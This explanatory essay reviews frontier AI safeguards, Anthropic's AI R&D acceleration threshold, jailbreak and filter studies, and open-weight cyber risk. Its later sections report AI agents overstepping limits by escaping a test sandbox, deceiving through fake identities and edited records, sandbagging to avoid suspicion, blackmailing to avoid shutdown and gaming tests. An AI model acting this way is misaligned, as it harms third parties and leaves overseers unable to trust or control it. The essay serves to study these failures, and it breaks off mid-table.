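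In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to set out the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had reached this level, but found that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

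This time, Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This gave readers much of the analysis the higher standard would have required, while the formal finding stayed the same. That is a sensible response to doubt, but the precaution was a report, which does not contain a model the way a filter or a security barrier does.

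The evidence for that finding was thin. METR's tests and similar ones were becoming saturated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the limited choice of answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In the report, Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research, but overlooked the possibility that partial automation could already speed it up considerably.

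METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of the best support for the conclusion therefore did not exist when Anthropic made the decision.

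### How Anthropic's research threshold was met

Anthropic considers the current threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires that the company "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace they would have reached without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

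In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on models it had in use by July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production software, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public report with the private version, which was less certain. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private report, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public report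 had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Under the rule Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025, that degree of doubt would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. The research threshold instead requires Anthropic to determine that the pace has doubled or will double, so a model is treated as below the threshold while this is in doubt.

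METR published a second study on the same day, based on 11 weeks of work and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) gives the range of results.

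| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures do not show whether the pace is above or below two. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it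 could help other developers move faster. METR had not tried the unreleased models itself.

Earlier estimates had mostly been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that six weeks earlier, a system card for one of Anthropic's models had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Another estimate was about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. If a company's estimates keep rising as better data arrive, it has a reason to act before the central estimate reaches the threshold.

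Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Part of her argument concerns how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they may have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better algorithms is proportional to the square root of each:

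rate of improvement ∝ √labour × √compute

With compute unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new idea becomes harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but the model is very simple and METR regards the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation does explain how researchers can feel ten times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast.

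On November 10, 2026, five days after METR's assessments, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The company had warned in the same prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, and acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the work that produced it is finished, so acting on a forecast lets the company respond somewhat earlier.

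As Zinner points out, the drawback is that readers cannot judge the forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. The finding that the threshold was met is more credible because a company with a strong commercial interest in moving quickly had no obvious reason to declare this too early. A finding that no acceleration was coming would deserve much less trust on the same evidence.

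It is also unclear what the finding requires Anthropic to do. The policy's plans for this stage include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic does not promise to follow the policy's stricter industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Outside review becomes compulsory if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But the November finding was about expected progress, and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

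### Ability and risk

Critics object that thresholds are based on what a model can do, while the decision to release it should depend on how much harm it is likely to cause. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, detect one or find an adequate safeguard. They argue that developers should give numbers, even partly guessed ones, because others can then challenge them.

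A developer can reply that ability is easier to measure. It can give a model a chemistry problem today, but it cannot observe how many people will try to misuse the model next year or how many of them will have a laboratory. A threshold also lets the company decide what it will do before it has a finished product and a launch date. This reply works well for biological weapons, where testers can break the task into steps and see which ones the model can perform, but less well for automated research. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026 and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much.

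METR's review of the July models found that the threshold might have been crossed but that catastrophic risk was low. This supports the critics on one point, that crossing the threshold is different from posing a high catastrophic risk. The threshold is still useful because a model can need closer examination before it is likely to cause a disaster. Risk also depends on the number of users, since thousands of people with access to a moderately capable model could cause more harm than a handful with access to a better one.

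## Misuse that gets past the safeguards

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, or its developer treats it as if it has, any remaining margin depends on safeguards. A trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives some idea of what an attacker would gain if those safeguards failed. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but not Claude scored 25% on an expert marking scheme. Those with Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, though every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had set the threshold for its stronger standard at 2.8 times.

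### How the layers combine

Developers use several safeguards so that one may stop a request that another misses. Refusal training, filters and account checks can all stop a request before the user gets a full answer. Account checks can also make a model stricter with some users. For example, OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Review and rapid response happen after a dangerous answer has gone out, so they mainly limit how long an attacker can continue.

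Suppose three layers each stop 90% of dangerous requests before the user gets an answer. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three layers of safeguards each stop 90% of misuse requests when tested alone, and they fail independently, 0.1% of those requests get through. If the same requests defeat all three, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. The true figure is usually somewhere in between, but even a small overlap raises it sharply. If 1 request in 100 uses a trick that works on every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 1.1% get through, more than ten times as many as with fully independent layers.

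A company's filters and its main model are likely to share some weaknesses when the company builds the filters from its own language models and trains them on similar examples. A disguise that hides the purpose of a request from the main model may hide it from a filter too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to reduce this overlap. The team at Anthropic combined an ordinary filter, which reads the text, with a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity while it answers. The two picked up partly different signals and worked better together than either did alone. Developers can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against each layer separately and then against all of them together, which is more informative than multiplying the layers' separate scores.

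### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000.

Detection changes this because failed attempts leave traces. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. An unnoticed failure only leads to another try, so what matters is whether a success or a ban comes first. For someone who keeps going until one of them happens, the chance of success is:

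s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

With s at 0.1% and d at 1%, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being detected. It takes about 91 attempts on average for one or the other to happen. The table also shows results for an attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
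| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 61% |
| 5% | 2% | 18% |

Bans achieve little if a banned user can open a new account for free. They work much better when the developer checks identities or payment details, or can link a new account to an old one.

One dangerous answer may also not be enough, since Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of getting through, the chance of getting 30 would be practically zero. But the attempts are no longer independent once someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field. The attacker has to find it only once and can then keep using it until the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability. Developers therefore focus much of their testing on universal jailbreaks.

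The assumption about months of help may be wrong. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, but says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if someone could do this.

### The average attack and the best attacker

A refusal rate, such as the 91.5% that OpenAI reports for Astra on its cyber jailbreak tests, is an average over a set of test requests, so it depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose 10,000 attackers make one attempt each. All but ten copy well-known tricks, which the safeguards stop 99.9% of the time. The other ten are experts, and the safeguards stop them half the time. The safeguards still stop 99.85% of all attempts, but the experts account for a third of the successful attacks.

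Developers need to know both the average and how long the best attackers take to get through the safeguards. The average is useful for comparing versions of a model and for assessing crimes that depend on volume, since most criminals will use whatever is easy to find. The second figure is more relevant to a catastrophe that a single person could cause.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. An earlier version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), covered two of the models and found that both resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises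 almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies over repeated tries, and the models were more vulnerable to these attacks than the overall figures suggested.

Human testers can be more inventive. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to get past successive versions of Anthropic's filters, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer was useful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

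| Filter system | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Queries per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Answer checked together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The newer designs look about twice as strong, but the flaw counts are small. If the second system had been no better than the first, testers would still have found two flaws or fewer about one time in five. The time testers needed is further evidence of progress. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, and they took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack did this to the second system, and it took 100 hours to find.

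Nobody in the paid programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and better-equipped attackers may do more. More than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for the final version, which added the probes. A month after the paper came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

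An attacker who gets past a filter may also get worse help than the model could otherwise give. When Cunningham and colleagues used two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two results suggests that another jailbreak could reduce accuracy less.

Developers and hackers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others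 could find it. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have scored well above zero, but would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. This makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but it means a severity score can fall without any improvement in the safeguards.

### The misuse that remains

Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biological filters, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. It also pays firms to search criminal forums. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. It had privately found jailbreaks that were not public,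 and these took longer to fix than it had hoped.

That is a good record for public jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence about secret ones. Anthropic admits that its searches of private forums may have found nothing because they didn't reach the right places. It had also planned to look for jailbreaks by reviewing users' conversations afterward, but has since made this a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". Doing less of this review weakens any claim that nobody is getting past the safeguards.

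Anthropic lists other routes to the same help. Someone could find a jailbreak and keep it secret, or buy one. They could take over a customer account that has no filter, steal the model, or learn enough from questions that each seem harmless. Anthropic considers each route unlikely and calls the overall contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It gives no probabilities, so readers cannot add up the risks from each route or compare the total with a numerical limit.

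### Blocking too much

A developer can always block more requests, but dangerous requests are rare, so most of the people a filter stops are innocent. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious. A filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system, would stop 5,000 requests. Even if it caught all 100 malicious ones, 98% of the requests it stopped would be legitimate. An earlier version blocked 0.38%, which would be 38,000 requests. Reducing false alarms contributes to safety as well as convenience, because it lets a developer apply a strict filter without driving users away.

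The problem is worst in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which the filter should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has a better way of limiting access to people it can trust.
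- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic considers this mostly defensive but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs, which the filter sometimes blocks by mistake.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. This margin is a filter setting, and it burdens legitimate users. If a hospital's security team cannot get help finding a hole in its software, the hole stays open to an attacker who uses a different model. Past a certain point, stricter filtering can therefore increase total harm, even though the developer's own misuse figures would improve.

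The main answer to this problem is trusted-access programmes, which loosen the restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

Anthropic exempts some users from its biological filters. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people have them. A separate version for the US government runs without these filters on classified networks, which only people with security clearances can use. Each exemption creates another account worth stealing. If each of 10,000 users had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of misusing the access or losing their credentials to someone who would, the chance of at least one such case would be almost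 10% a year. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began approving individual employees who could show a need. This reduces the number of exposed accounts and adds little work for researchers beyond some paperwork. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time, so the quality of its vetting will matter more.

### Stolen and published weights

Theft of the weights is the extreme case of safeguards failing together. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

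Anthropic's 2024 security plans included hardware keys, fake weights as bait for intruders, and temporary access to weights that requires a colleague's approval. The company now considers theft difficult for most attackers, except state-backed ones and the sophisticated insiders it excluded from its standard in 2025. A state might keep a stolen model for itself, in which case the average criminal would gain nothing. A public leak would be worse, but Anthropic thinks one is unlikely, partly because it expects to notice and act to shut the leaked model down. That could work against a website that offers the model as a service, but not against copies people had already downloaded.

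A developer that publishes its weights accepts from the start that some misuse will get past its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with attacks. Stronger refusals might not have helped for long, since *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, notes that safeguards added late in training have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining.

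The alternative is to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by removing text on dual-use topics, mainly biological ones, before training began. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments). They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, so a filtered model is less safe with a search engine than without one.

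Moonshot tried something similar with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot wanted to avoid open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

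| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. If its failures were random, a second try at each task would raise its success rate from 81% to 96%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. Cutting material from the later training would have left in place whatever K3 already knew, which may partly explain the modest effect. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer can leave out facts about a pathogen without making a model much worse at most other things, but it is harder to remove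 a model's ability to exploit bugs while keeping it excellent at programming.

Moonshot's choice of limit is also open to question. The best closed models were still ahead of K3.1 Pro, so the release did not extend the absolute frontier. But those models have filters and account checks, which a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro lacks, so other open models are a better comparison for judging marginal risk. Moonshot has a stronger case there, since DeepSeek's model scored higher on the same test.

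AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, roughly five months after Mythos 5 came out. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That gap is around how long defenders have to prepare for attackers who have the same abilities without the restrictions. Moonshot replies that open models also help defenders, including organisations with old software that nobody else examines. That benefit is real, but it depends on those organisations finding and fixing their flaws before someone else uses the same model to exploit them.

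How long a margin inside a model lasts is also uncertain. AISI tested data filtering in open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective but not necessarily durable against further training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models' hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. A developer can replace a weak filter on a hosted model within days, but Moonshot cannot do this for downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro, so the model's margin had to be large enough at release to cover every later improvement in tools and retraining methods.

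## Harmful actions by the model itself

Filters on users' requests do little when nobody has asked for anything harmful. An agent, a model that works through long tasks with tools such as a web browser, can cause damage while following an ordinary instruction. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used the term "sabotage" for the most serious version of this. A model with wide access inside an AI company or a government would tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Changing the results of safety research would count as sabotage, even if the model did it by mistake.

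### Overstepping, deception and other goals

A model oversteps its authority when it tries to finish a task by doing something nobody has permitted, as the OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Since the model acts this way to finish the task, limiting what it can access should contain much of the harm.

A model can also deceive its users about what it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card about a model that gained unauthorised access to the answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such deception may do little direct harm, but it can hide larger problems because developers rely on what models report about their own work.

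A model with goals of its own would be more dangerous, because the goals would carry over from one task to the next. Most examples so far come from staged scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. It is often hard to tell from one episode whether a model has a goal beyond the task, since a hidden goal and stubborn pursuit of the task can lead to the same actions.

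### The argument for low risk

The usual case for releasing a model despite these dangers has three premises: the model lacks the ability to do grave harm, it lacks the tendency, and someone would notice and stop it in time. A catastrophe happens only if all three are false. If T is the tendency, A the ability and U the failure of anyone to stop the model, then:

P(harm) = P(T) × P(A | T) × P(U | T and A)

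If these are, for illustration, 2%, 5% and 20%, the chance of harm is 2 in 10,000, even though no single premise is especially strong.

Anthropic made a longer version of this argument in its August 2026 Risk Report. It claimed that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unseen. It also made claims about the models' tendency to do harm, including misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic thought mitigation of catastrophic harm was "likely" if the misalignment was known or situation-specific, but only "somewhat likely" if it was hidden and present almost everywhere.

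In February, it was easier to argue that Anthropic's models lacked the ability to carry out severe sabotage, because their reliability on complex tasks and long software projects was limited. Anthropic considered such sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable and people reviewed their work closely. It thought such harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic has since moved towards the second situation, and Claude now writes most of its production code.

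In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of what AI agents could do, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's (2026) summary, agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning one outside the developer's control, but could not have made it robust. The assessment excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. It is also nine months old, so its finding about what models cannot do may no longer hold.

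The other two premises also weaken as models become more capable. A model that struggles with long plans will probably also struggle to behave well throughout every test or to hide its actions from monitors. A more capable model might manage both, so good test results and monitors that flag nothing provide less reassurance.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that establishing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. In July 2026, the institute got evidence on this question by accident.

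### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had been running a hacking challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models, an agent had gone outside the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

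In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had created some of the conditions for this behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and giving no specific instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge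 properly, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had already found four cases of its own in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

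Anthropic also gave a milder account in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic described cases of Claude hacking real people as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals (letter included in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Both explanations can be partly right. A badly configured test gives a model the opportunity to attack strangers, but a well-aligned model would stop when it saw evidence that they were real.

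### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if given evidence that the situation was real. The researchers restarted the model from the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its work so far, which agents on long tasks write periodically. The additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not reach anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

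After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is a high rate of violating an explicit prohibition.

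Tests that ask a model what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, could entirely miss harmful actions by the model. Mythos 5 could answer such questions correctly and still act wrongly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently did the same, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions was smaller when the researchers worded the question differently.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for this claim. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many real programmers have such files. Another was that the dates were in 2026, although that was the actual year. All the invalid arguments favoured continuing the attack. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that reached convenient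 conclusions, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table gives the results for seven models. An eighth model, OpenAI's Astra, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
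| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score is largely evidence of limited ability. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its task, which is better evidence about its tendencies. Still, 300 runs without an attack are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 3% if the second and third runs of each scenario add no information.

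### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when they suspected a test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

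Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model has said its surroundings aren't real.

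The problem is acute for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, an apparent improvement on 39% for Mythos 5. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

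Let s be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is:

s × a + (1 − s) × u

For a release decision, u may matter most, because a model should have less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use. The measured rate is close to u when s is small, but it barely constrains u when s is large.

| Model | Suspects a test | Measured rate | Possible rate without suspicion |
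|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2% | 39% | 38% to 40% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 96% | 3.1% | 0% to 78% |

These ranges only illustrate the difficulty, because they combine rates from Anthropic's test with shares from two different AISI tests. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Mythos 5.2 may be much safer than Mythos 5, but the 3.1% figure alone isn't enough to show that. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion that it was being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

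Counting only the suspicions a model writes down may also give too low a figure. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

If a model can recognise tests, researchers can try changing what it believes about them. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, did this in July 2026 to find out whether a model followed its developer's wishes or its grader's.

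In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model act alike, so the developer cannot tell them apart by their scores.

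The researchers separated them by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran the experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

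| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

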